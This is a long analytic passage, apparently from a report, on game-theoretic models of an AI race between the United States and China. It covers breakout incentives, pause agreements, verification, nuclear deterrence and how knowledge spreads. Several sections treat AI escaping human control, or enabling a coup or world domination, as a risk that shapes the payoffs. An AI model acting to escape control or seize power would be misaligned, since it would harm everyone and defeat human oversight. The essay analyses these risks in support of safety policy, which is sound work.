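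They also compared the likely gaps between rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years after the United States, even with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. If an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, a lead of months or years could let the leader secure a monopoly on AI much more easily than the United States could have preserved its nuclear monopoly. The leader might then enforce safety rules on everyone else, filling the role of the missing court while still being one of the parties.

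Withstanding sanctions takes less power than dominating the world. If a cheater became immune to punishment but gained no further power, it might go on getting 5 per round instead of 10. Enough patience could then prevent a breakout unless its chance of success was better than even. Bostrom's 2014 definition of a decisive strategic advantage set the higher standard of complete world domination. A country that reached it would have nothing to fear from the other parties to a broken agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models the race itself. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each has an incentive to neglect safety to finish first. Greater hostility between the teams can make a disaster more likely.

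Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that if both governments took AI seriously enough to worry about its dangers, they would also see that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) In the running example, the evidence that would convince governments to agree to a hold would also convince them that p and D are large.

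Aschenbrenner contrasts AI agreements with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of weapons each. Neither could have gained a decisive lead by secretly building more, so the agreement was stable. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would have been unstable, since the first country to build a few would have had a huge advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks AI agreements would be similarly unstable if a lead of a few months could be decisive.

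Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition, with technology 20 or 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner suggests that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring a similar military advantage. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though, so the comparison depends on his claim that superintelligence could find and disable a rival's nuclear forces.

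Aschenbrenner's solution is for the United States and its allies to win the race. Once their victory was certain, they would offer China a share of the benefits of superintelligence and a guarantee not to interfere in its affairs. By Powell's reasoning, the United States would also find it easiest to break its promises at that point. China might accept the deal because it had no better option, as Aschenbrenner expects, but the prospect of the deal would give it little reason to stop racing beforehand.

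Anthropic makes a weaker claim about the prize. In its June 2026 report, a quiet defector stands to inherit "the lead", which need not be permanent. Anthropic also draws a different conclusion from Aschenbrenner's. It wants to build systems that would let companies check that others around the world had stopped. With those systems in place, it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Checking would ease the fear of being the only one to pause, but it would reduce the temptation to cheat only if it exposed a breakout early enough for rivals to stop it, which would lower p. Goldstein points out that Anthropic's discussion of a pause never mentions China, the country whose conduct would be hardest to check.

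The boldest version is a 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, which describes the period of monopoly as "near infinity for the winner and fatal for the loser". Neither side could gain by striking first under nuclear deterrence, but the article argues that AI gives each side a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before its rival can. It calls this situation the "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is dangerous but are more afraid of losing.

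Tan's *The Suicide Region* formalizes this idea. Standard investment theory predicts that investors will wait when a project's outcome is very uncertain, but the United States and China are speeding up even though they acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this with a model in which either side can act first at any moment and the risk of catastrophe depends on what the players do. In this model, waiting is no longer worthwhile once a rival can take the prize in the meantime.

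### Root's models of the race

Philip Root's paper for the research organisation RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), adds these pressures one at a time. It begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

Root then introduces "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AI breakthrough might make possible. Further versions let the game repeat and allow preemptive strikes. Each change strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

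In the folk theorems, repetition makes cooperation possible. The running example suggests how repetition could instead undermine it, as powerful weapons or first strikes would be expected to. If a breakout can bring a permanent prize, a longer future makes that prize more valuable, and when p is above 2/9 this matters more than the punishment.

Root finds conditions that could support cooperation only in the last version, where the risks of misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous technology build up over time.

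### What has to be true

The argument works only if p is high enough, but a fairly low p can be enough. In the running example, the threat of racing forever cannot deter even a breakout with a 75% chance of failing. The relevant p is the estimate made by the country considering cheating, which may be uncertain or wrong.

How high p has to be depends on how much better permanent dominance is than a continued hold.

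| Value of permanent dominance per period (D) | Chance of success above which no patience is enough |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 100 | 2% |

If D were 3 or less, no chance of success would be high enough to make a sufficiently patient player attempt a breakout. So someone who thinks a breakout would defeat deterrence has to believe that ruling a rival is worth much more than living safely alongside it. That is easier to believe of a government that expects its rival to treat it badly, or that wants to remake the world, than of one that mainly wants to be left alone.

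The prize also has to be permanent, or last longer than the players care about, to make the threat useless. Suppose a breakout has a 50% chance of success, but dominance ends after 20 rounds and both sides then race for 1 each per round. A player with δ = 0.95 would still break out, because that is worth about 79 and holding is worth 60. But a player with δ = 0.99 would hold, because holding is worth 300 and breaking out only about 185. If dominance is temporary, a patient enough player will again care more about the punishment that follows.

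Finally, the winner has to survive the race and keep control of its own AI. Anthropic warns that small faults in today's models could compound as AI systems build their successors, until people lose control of them. If a breakout is likely to end that way, the winning country will not get 10 per period, and it will be more like the countries that ruined their fishery than like the firm with a monopoly.

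## The case that shared danger makes restraint self-enforcing

In the fishery example, neither country had to punish the other for overfishing, because the collapse of the stock left both with nothing. Some people expect a race to superintelligence to work the same way. AI that escaped human control would threaten the country that built it as much as anyone else. A government that took this danger seriously might therefore keep to a pause even if nobody could punish it for cheating.

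Rendall and colleagues describe loss of control as the new risk in an AI race. Countries in earlier arms races had to worry that a rival would overtake them or that the race would lead to war. If the winner of an AI race lost control of its AI, the AI could dominate everyone, including the winner.

### Adding a catastrophe to the running example

Suppose that breaking a hold carries a chance c of a shared catastrophe, which leaves both countries with −10 per round forever. If there is no catastrophe, the cheater gets 10 per round with probability p and 1 per round otherwise, as before. The cheater can now expect, in each later round,

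V = (1−c)[pD + (1−p)P] − 10c.

At p = 0.5, V is 5.5 − 15.5c. With no danger (c = 0), V is 5.5, well above the 3 per round from holding. V falls to 3 when c reaches about 16%, and above that a very patient country will hold. Less patient countries also care about the immediate gain from cheating, so deterring them takes a somewhat greater danger, about 18% at δ = 0.9 and 20% at δ = 0.76.

The danger needed to deter a very patient country depends on how likely the breakout is to succeed and how bad the catastrophe would be.

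| Chance of permanent dominance if there is no catastrophe (p) | Catastrophe worth 0 per round | Worth −10 | Worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 16% | 2.4% |
| 0.8 | 63% | 29% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 70% | 35% | 6.4% |

A patient government that saw a 10% chance of something in the last column would not be tempted to break out, even if breaking out was sure to bring dominance as long as it avoided catastrophe. Patience also favors restraint again once c is high enough. At p = 0.5 and c = 0.3, breaking out leaves a country with δ = 0.9 about 17 worse off in total, and one with δ = 0.99 about 211 worse off.

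### From prisoner's dilemma to trust dilemma

If the danger is great enough, each side does best to hold back as long as the other does. But if one side races, the other still does better by racing. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the other to go after rabbits should hunt rabbits too. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both Nash equilibria, but both hunters prefer the stag.

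Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. The United States therefore builds, but it would wait if it thought the chance of China building was below 10%.

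The same thing happens in the running example. Take p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and δ = 0.9. If the United States is sure that China will hold, holding is worth 30 and breaking out about 27. If it is sure that China will break out, breaking out as well is worth about −10 and holding about −14. So the United States should hold unless it thinks a Chinese breakout is more than about 42% likely. That threshold rises to 89% if c is 0.4 and falls to 12% if c is 0.18.

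These figures assume that a second racer adds no danger. If it raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 25%, the United States would do better to hold even if it knew China was racing.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because it only has to reduce each side's doubts below a critical level. They also see little need for enforcement, such as the air strikes on illicit data centres that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has said states should be willing to carry out. The figures above support them if the danger is well above the threshold. If it is only just above, a small suspicion is enough to start a race, so verification would have to be very good.

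Katzke and Futerman consider why arms control is rare even when arms races are costly. They cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think this is less of a problem for superintelligence, because building it would take enormous data centres that look different from those used for most civilian AI, and no economy would depend on it yet. They admit this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to train with far fewer chips.

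### Why the prize and the danger may come together

People who favour racing believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if these beliefs are right, racing is extremely dangerous.

A decisive lead probably requires very fast AI progress, because gradual progress would give rivals time to keep up or interfere. Fast progress also leaves little time to develop new ways of controlling AI, and the existing ways may not work on systems many times more capable. An AI that could defeat every rival's armed forces could presumably also defeat those of the country that built it.

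In the running example, this means anyone who thinks p is high should think c is high too. But c might not rise enough. If p goes from 0.3 to 0.8, the chance of catastrophe needed to deter a patient country rises from 5% to 29%. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so they can't show that c would rise that much.

They also warn of war, because a rival might attack before the project was finished. Another danger is that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have as great an advantage over their own country as over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier. The risk of a coup is a good reason for American voters and legislators to oppose a race, but it may not deter the people who expect to be in charge.

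Katzke and Futerman also assume that states mainly want to survive and don't seek dominance for its own sake. In the running example, this would keep D close to 3, so even a small danger would make a patient country hold.

### How great the danger has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, replies to the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash argues that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country whose rival built it in secret could not build its own in retaliation. Ash concludes that deterrence would fail unless the chance of catastrophe were "well north of 50%".

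The essay sets out a single-round game in which both sides get 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. If somebody does, the winner keeps control of it with probability 1−c, gaining W, and the loser loses the same amount. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe worth −K. Building while the other side holds is then worth (1−c)W − cK, which is negative if

c > W/(W+K).

Ash's 50% is correct if the catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to make both sides prefer to hold, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The game has no later rounds, so neither side can retaliate. The essay's conclusion that an agreement is possible is therefore compatible with Ash's point that the loser could not respond.

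The worse it would be to lose, the more the two sides have to trust each other, although this threshold stays the same. If c is 20% and catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than 56% likely to build. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, that figure falls to 29%.

One reader of the essay objected that W might be very large. For example, a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, and so might accept a risk that most citizens would not.

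Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study how four variables affect whether a moratorium would be in a state's own interest: the gap in capability between two states, the advantage of winning, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Each state can race or pause. Racing makes a state faster but brings a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins (a figure based on surveys of AI researchers), while pausing makes it slower but completely safe. Their main result is that pausing serves both states' interests if the cost of losing control is high enough relative to the other variables.

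| World | What the two states do |
|---|---|
| **Preemption** | Both race |
| **Trust** | Both pause if each trusts the other to, and otherwise both race |
| **Subversion** | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| **Safe Harmony** | Both pause, whatever each expects of the other |

The paper's formulas give the boundaries for two equally capable states when the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale). The states are in the Preemption world until catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, in the Trust world from there to about 8.9 times, and in Safe Harmony above that. If uncertainty doubles, these boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners gives a state less of an edge. They also fall if the winner's advantage is smaller.

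The state that is behind is usually harder to restrain. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have a 95% chance of winning if both pause. The leader will pause no matter how mild the catastrophe would be, but the state behind will race unless catastrophe is at least about 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If China is behind, as most observers think, it would have the stronger incentive to cheat.

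But a state gives up less by pausing in this model than it would under a real hold, because it can still be the first to build superintelligence. In the example with equal states, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of winning even if its rival races. A state that kept to a real hold while its rival raced would probably have almost no chance, so it would hold only if the danger were greater than the model requires for a pause.

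Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a simpler model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Cooperation becomes more stable when the two countries believe the downsides of speeding up outweigh the advantage of being first, but they may still end up racing.

### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two AI companies would slow down to a safe pace without any government making them. Drew Fudenberg had earlier helped prove the folk theorem for discounted games.

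At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research raises a threshold, like the safety range in Carlsmith's model, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above this threshold, disaster can strike at any time. As that firm gets further above it, the hazard, or probability of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises. Pausing does not remove the danger until the threshold catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

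Until then, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at the rate

exp(αA₁ − βA₂), with α > β > 0.

So a firm's profits grow as its own AI improves and shrink as its rival's does, but both firms gain if both improve equally.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, two level firms race up to the safety threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are slightly above the threshold, they wait for it to catch up, and if they are far above it, they keep racing. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may go some distance above the threshold, but then pauses until its rival or the threshold catches up, unless it does better by racing forever.

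The main theorem is about Markov perfect equilibria, in which firms respond only to their current capabilities and the current safety threshold. Firms therefore cannot punish one another for past actions, so any pacing has to be in their interest without such threats. The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold exactly as harmful as the actual hazard does.

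| Effective hazard | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, and never permanent pacing by two level firms at the threshold |
| From (1−g)(α−β) to (1−g)α | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1−g)α | Above 1.0 | Pacing but not racing |

The lower cutoff depends on how the growth that both firms gain by racing compares with the danger they take on. Profits grow at the rate α−β if both race, and at g(α−β) if both pace. With a discount rate of 3 and the numbers above, pacing forever is worth 0.4 times a firm's initial rate of profit. Racing is worth about 0.43 times that rate at a constant hazard of 0.3, and about 0.37 times at 0.7. These hazards are very high because α = 2 makes profits grow extremely fast. If racing added only ten percentage points a year to growth, a hazard of about 10% a year would be enough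 to make pacing better.

The upper cutoff applies to a firm whose rival never slows down. Only the leader can reduce the danger, because the danger depends on the more capable firm. If the leader slows to speed g, it gives up (1−g)α of its own growth and lets its rival catch up. Above the upper cutoff, even a brief period of safety is worth that loss, so racing forever is no longer the best response to a racing rival.

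Between the cutoffs, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other firm to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is at the safety threshold and slightly ahead of the other. If the other firm will start pacing once it has caught up, the leader slows down and both are safe from then on. If the other firm will keep racing, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing at once is worth 0.3448. This small difference is enough to keep both racing although both would rather pace, which makes this another trust dilemma.

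Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less growth by staying safe. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also helps if the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because a race is then most dangerous in its later stages.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on the past, including the grim trigger. Their Proposition 3 assumes that the hazard never exceeds (1−g)α. The firms can then sustain permanent pacing if and only if each prefers it to mutual racing at every capability level they will reach. With the profits above, this condition gives the same lower cutoff as before, (1−g)(α−β). So the threat of punishment does not make permanent pacing possible at any lower level of danger.

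Above the upper cutoff, the grim trigger is not credible, because a firm would not want to race forever after its rival had cheated. But the threat is also unnecessary there, because the danger itself is enough to restrain firms. All of this assumes that firms see each other's progress immediately. Pacing is harder to sustain when they find out late. *Racing to Ruin*, another 2026 paper by the same two economists, studies the speed of monitoring further.

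### What permanent dominance would change

In this model, the leader earns more than its rival but never eliminates it. Both firms have the same top speed however capable their AI becomes, so there is no intelligence explosion. The model is therefore not a rebuttal to the argument that a successful breakout removes the punishment.

To extend the same example, suppose a firm can try to shut its rival down for good. The attempt succeeds immediately with probability p, and if it fails, both firms race forever. At a constant hazard of 0.7, the grim trigger would otherwise work. Pacing together is still worth 0.4 and racing together 0.37. But a firm that succeeds no longer loses profits as its rival improves, and racing alone is worth about 0.59 to it. The attempt is worth making if p is above about 14%.

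A higher hazard doesn't necessarily fix this. At a hazard of 1.2, a firm that had eliminated its rival would prefer to pace alone, which is worth 0.5. The danger of a long race would not deter a firm from trying to eliminate its rival, because it could be safe again as soon as it won. If failure merely returned both firms to pacing together, any chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile, unless the attempt itself was dangerous. At p = 0.5, the attempt would have to carry at least an 11% chance of disaster to deter the firm.

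Whether restraint holds therefore depends on how much danger a country has to accept before it wins. A country that could win with AI that is only slightly unsafe might take that risk, then stop and impose safety rules on everyone else, as Shulman and Armstrong thought a leader might. If Katzke and Futerman are right that only extremely fast progress can bring a decisive lead, most of the danger comes before victory, and this plan is much less attractive.

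### When somebody is already racing

Shared danger is a reason not to start a race, but it may not justify leaving one that is already under way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the choice between deploying superintelligent AI first and letting a rival do so. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each side 1,000. The leader can expect 50 − 500 − 10 = −460. The follower can expect −500, because it would suffer the same catastrophe but gets no prize, so deploying first is better by 40.

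If the loss from catastrophe were 10,000 instead, both sides would expect to do far worse, but deploying first would still be better by exactly 40. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. The loss is the same for leader and follower, so it doesn't affect which of them a country would rather be.

If neither side deployed, both would get 0, and neither would want to become the leader, whose payoff is −460. Tan's follower can't choose that outcome, because its rival has already deployed. Tan similarly distinguishes this model from that of Abraham and colleagues, in which countries can still decide to cooperate. A hold starts while cooperation is still possible, so the cancellation effect does not show that a hold must fail. But it does suggest that if a hold broke down, fear of catastrophe alone would not restore it.

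The danger can encourage racing if each side thinks its own AI is safer. Suppose a country believes its AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. It would then expect going first to reduce the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Going first is therefore worth an extra 100 to the country if it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, and an extra 1,000 if it counts it as a loss of 10,000. Tan calls this extra value the "saviour premium". The governments and companies most afraid of catastrophe might therefore race hardest, if they also distrust their rivals' safety work and expect those rivals to race.

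Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same problem among companies. In their model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms increases. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

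The model leaves some room for restraint. If one firm can convincingly commit to going more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Restraint is easier with few firms. A firm with one rival that is 90% likely to hold back may be willing to hold back as well, but with four such rivals acting independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 66%.

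### Whether both sides believe in the danger

A danger, even a real one, deters only those who believe in it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper by Roussel and colleagues, makes this point and judges from investment and rhetoric that the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to outweigh the downsides. It also argues that concern is growing. The paper cites a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, with more than 30,000 signatures, and a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity. Both are better evidence of concern among researchers and the public than among the officials who would decide whether to break a moratorium.

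Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the running example at p = 0.5, a 10% chance is too low to deter a breakout if catastrophe has a payoff of −10 per round, but more than enough if the payoff is −100. Two governments that agree on the probability could therefore still disagree about whether to race, because they differ on how bad catastrophe would be.

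Shared danger can enforce restraint only if both governments believe in it and each knows that the other does. If the United States thinks c is 30% and China thinks it is 5%, then at p = 0.5 China has reason to break out. The United States can foresee this and may decide to race first, even though it fears catastrophe more.

The danger may also shrink during the hold, as intended. If safety research cuts c from 30% to 10%, a patient government that was at first content to hold will want to break out at p = 0.5. Each side may then try to move slightly before the other, while the danger is still considerable. Roussel and colleagues similarly expect that if their game were played over time, states would pause only until getting ahead of the rival offered more benefit than further safety work.

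Fudenberg and Koh's model avoids part of this problem because its firms never agree to a fixed limit. As safety improves, both firms become more capable, so neither has to break the arrangement to benefit from safer AI. A hold could work the same way if the permitted level rose whenever safety research justified it. But in the model, firms below the safety threshold always race up to it, because doing so carries no risk. Shared danger can keep rivals from going beyond what they think is safe, but it gives them no reason to accept a stricter limit.

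## The case that no AI lead would be decisive or permanent

Fear of losing control of its AI would not restrain a government that was confident of keeping control. Another reply to the breakout argument applies even to that government: a lead in AI would not put the winner beyond punishment. If that is right, p, the chance that a breakout ends in permanent dominance, is close to zero. China could still respond to an American breakout by racing, and a δ of 0.5 would again be enough to sustain a hold.

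To reach permanent dominance, a country would have to turn better models into economic or military strength, disarm any nuclear-armed rival, and stay ahead while its ideas, models and chips spread. Sceptics doubt each step, and failure at any one would prevent permanent dominance.

### Turning better models into power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the American security think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and considers what it would do for the United States or China. It argues that building AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". A country with AGI would need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and CNAS expects that this will sometimes be unworkable. AGI could bring faster growth, influence over information and new weapons, but also loss of control and political upheaval, which could hurt the leader as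 much as its rival.

A lead in AI may be especially slow to produce military strength. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Armies still need large numbers of weapons such as drones. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so a country might design far better drones but still be unable to build many more of them. JPMorganChase describes China as betting on adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems, while the United States bets on having the most capable models. If China is right, the country with the best AI might not gain the most power from it.

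Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that their reasons for doubt are not conclusive. The best answer to them is that the leader may not have to turn its advantage into dominance straight away. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) describes how a small lead could grow in stages. Once automated AI research has widened its lead, a country uses its AI to interfere with rivals' AI projects while it builds up an economic, then an industrial, and eventually a military advantage. On this account, slow factories delay dominance but don't prevent it, provided that rivals can't catch up in the meantime, though each stage also gives them time to respond.

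Delaney also separates a decisive advantage, which leaves almost no chance of failing against any adversary, from an overwhelming one, which also allows success with almost no losses. A country with only a decisive advantage might still lose some of its cities or give up valuable trade. This matters for a hold because such losses have to be subtracted from D, the value of dominance. A government that could defeat China only by losing Los Angeles and Seattle might well prefer the 3 per round it gets from holding.

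### Disarming a nuclear-armed rival

A country that can still destroy its enemy's cities after being attacked has a second-strike capability. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, the policy researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani described three ways to take it away. The attacker could destroy every weapon at once, cut the communications that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived.

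Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint traces from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, or direct fleets of underwater drones. But the defender can jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, and China and Russia can keep their submarines in protected waters near home. Missing even one could be disastrous for the attacker, because a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

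China and Russia also carry missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. AI may help more with finding these launchers, since the task is largely spotting patterns in satellite images and intercepted signals. But the countermeasures are cheap. A defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and drive the real ones faster, none of which requires good AI.

Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider AI-assisted hacking the most plausible threat to command systems, and the hardest to assess. But each British missile submarine carries a letter that may instruct its commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack wiped out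 its leadership. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a missile defence system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

The attacker would have to do nearly all of this at the same moment, without rehearsal. Strategists disagree about how complete its success would have to be. Most academic theorists think destroying 90% of an arsenal gains little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20, and a government that thinks this way might attempt an imperfect strike.

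Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that nuclear arsenals have been safe so far because defeating them is too expensive, not because it is physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for a tenth of what it costs to stop them. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor cost $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford satellites that detect submarines' wakes, drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival that tried to keep up by building more missiles would pay more for each one than the leader paid to defeat it.

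Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. At two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28–48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21–22%. Even if AI made all of that free, costs would fall only two- or threefold, and the interceptor in the example would still cost more than the missile. To reach a tenfold saving, the remaining spending, which covers production, including materials and physical labour, would also have to fall by at least two-thirds. Pimpale does expect bigger savings on specialised components and on military products, where paperwork and security clearances raise the price.

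In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines a much larger jump, in which superintelligence finds even the quietest submarines and builds millions or billions of mouse-sized drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think this is possible but far from obvious. Nuclear weapons are simple, old machines that nobody can hack directly, and states that felt threatened would protect them better. They could let more people order a launch, or build more systems like Perimeter. A weak state could even hide a stockpile and threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating it in place, which no missile defence could prevent. All these measures would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

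Whether they would work depends on how quickly the defender could adopt them. In a scenario from a paper published by OpenAI, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. Navies would face a century's worth of new science by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had been deployed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani likewise accept that very fast AI progress could open "windows of vulnerability". A rival would see a leader filling the oceans with sensors or building a huge missile shield, but might not notice the leader becoming much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected. Even then, the leader's armed forces would need time to plan an attack, and its politicians would have to be willing to risk one.

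Doubts about a disarming strike are therefore strongest if AI progress is gradual, and weaker if there is an intelligence explosion, as the breakout argument usually assumes. Also, if the leader could disarm its rivals only for a limited time, it would have to act within that time to gain lasting dominance.

Even if nuclear deterrence survives, it protects only some things. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities over Ukraine. They expect that a country with much better AI could win proxy wars and push its rivals out of disputed regions, but could not safely invade a nuclear power. China's arsenal would therefore deter an American breakout only indirectly, by ensuring that China survived to impose other punishments and by limiting what the United States could gain. If this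 reduced D from 10 to 5, a breakout would need a 50% chance of success, instead of 22%, to tempt even the most patient government.

### Staying ahead while knowledge spreads

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the website Lawfare, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that competition in AI has no finish line. They say a country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, threatening it with annihilation, or destroying its ability to do AI research and watching it forever afterwards. Otherwise, the rival would keep working and would probably catch up, because knowledge about AI is hard to contain.

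The gap between the leading American and Chinese models has been small. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese but still some months behind the strongest public American models. The leading companies have better models they have not released, so the true gap may be larger.

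OpenAI kept its methods for o1 largely secret, but Arbel and Tokson think that releasing the model still helped competitors by proving that the approach worked. Competitors can also catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

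A rival could also steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, only the highest of which would keep out a determined and well-funded state. They put the leading AI companies at level 2 or 3, and doubt that a few months of quick fixes could get them to level 4 or 5. A leader that wanted to keep its lead might therefore have to improve its security before breaking out, which would take time and might alert its rivals.

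But a stolen model is of limited use without enough chips to run and improve it. Delaney notes that China might be unable to compete even if it had the same models as the United States. Chips are also harder to copy than ideas. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last for decades. One of their examples is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to make the most advanced processors, so their exception covers one of the main inputs to AI. They respond that better algorithms can partly make up for fewer chips, and that electricity may become the tighter limit, which would favour China.

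Other leaks might slow down during an intelligence explosion. If AI systems did nearly all the research, few people would know secrets worth stealing, and the leader's AI might defend the leader's computers better than a rival's AI could attack them. Theft would then have become harder by the time the lead started to matter.

Even a lead of constant length could become more valuable as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, challenged the view that only a sudden jump in AI could let one project dominate the world. Kokotajlo describes a soft takeoff as roughly a repeat of the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth 5 to 50 years of progress in the original Industrial Revolution. An army 50 years behind its enemy would be at a serious disadvantage, even if no single advance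 in those years had been dramatic.

This calculation assumes that the follower stays six months behind. If copying speeds up as much as invention does, the gap might shrink to days, and the leader would be no further ahead than before. Kokotajlo's own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* called a key argument in the original post "importantly flawed" and offered an improved version. The original post shows that gradual progress doesn't rule out a decisive lead, but it is weak evidence that one is likely.

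### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

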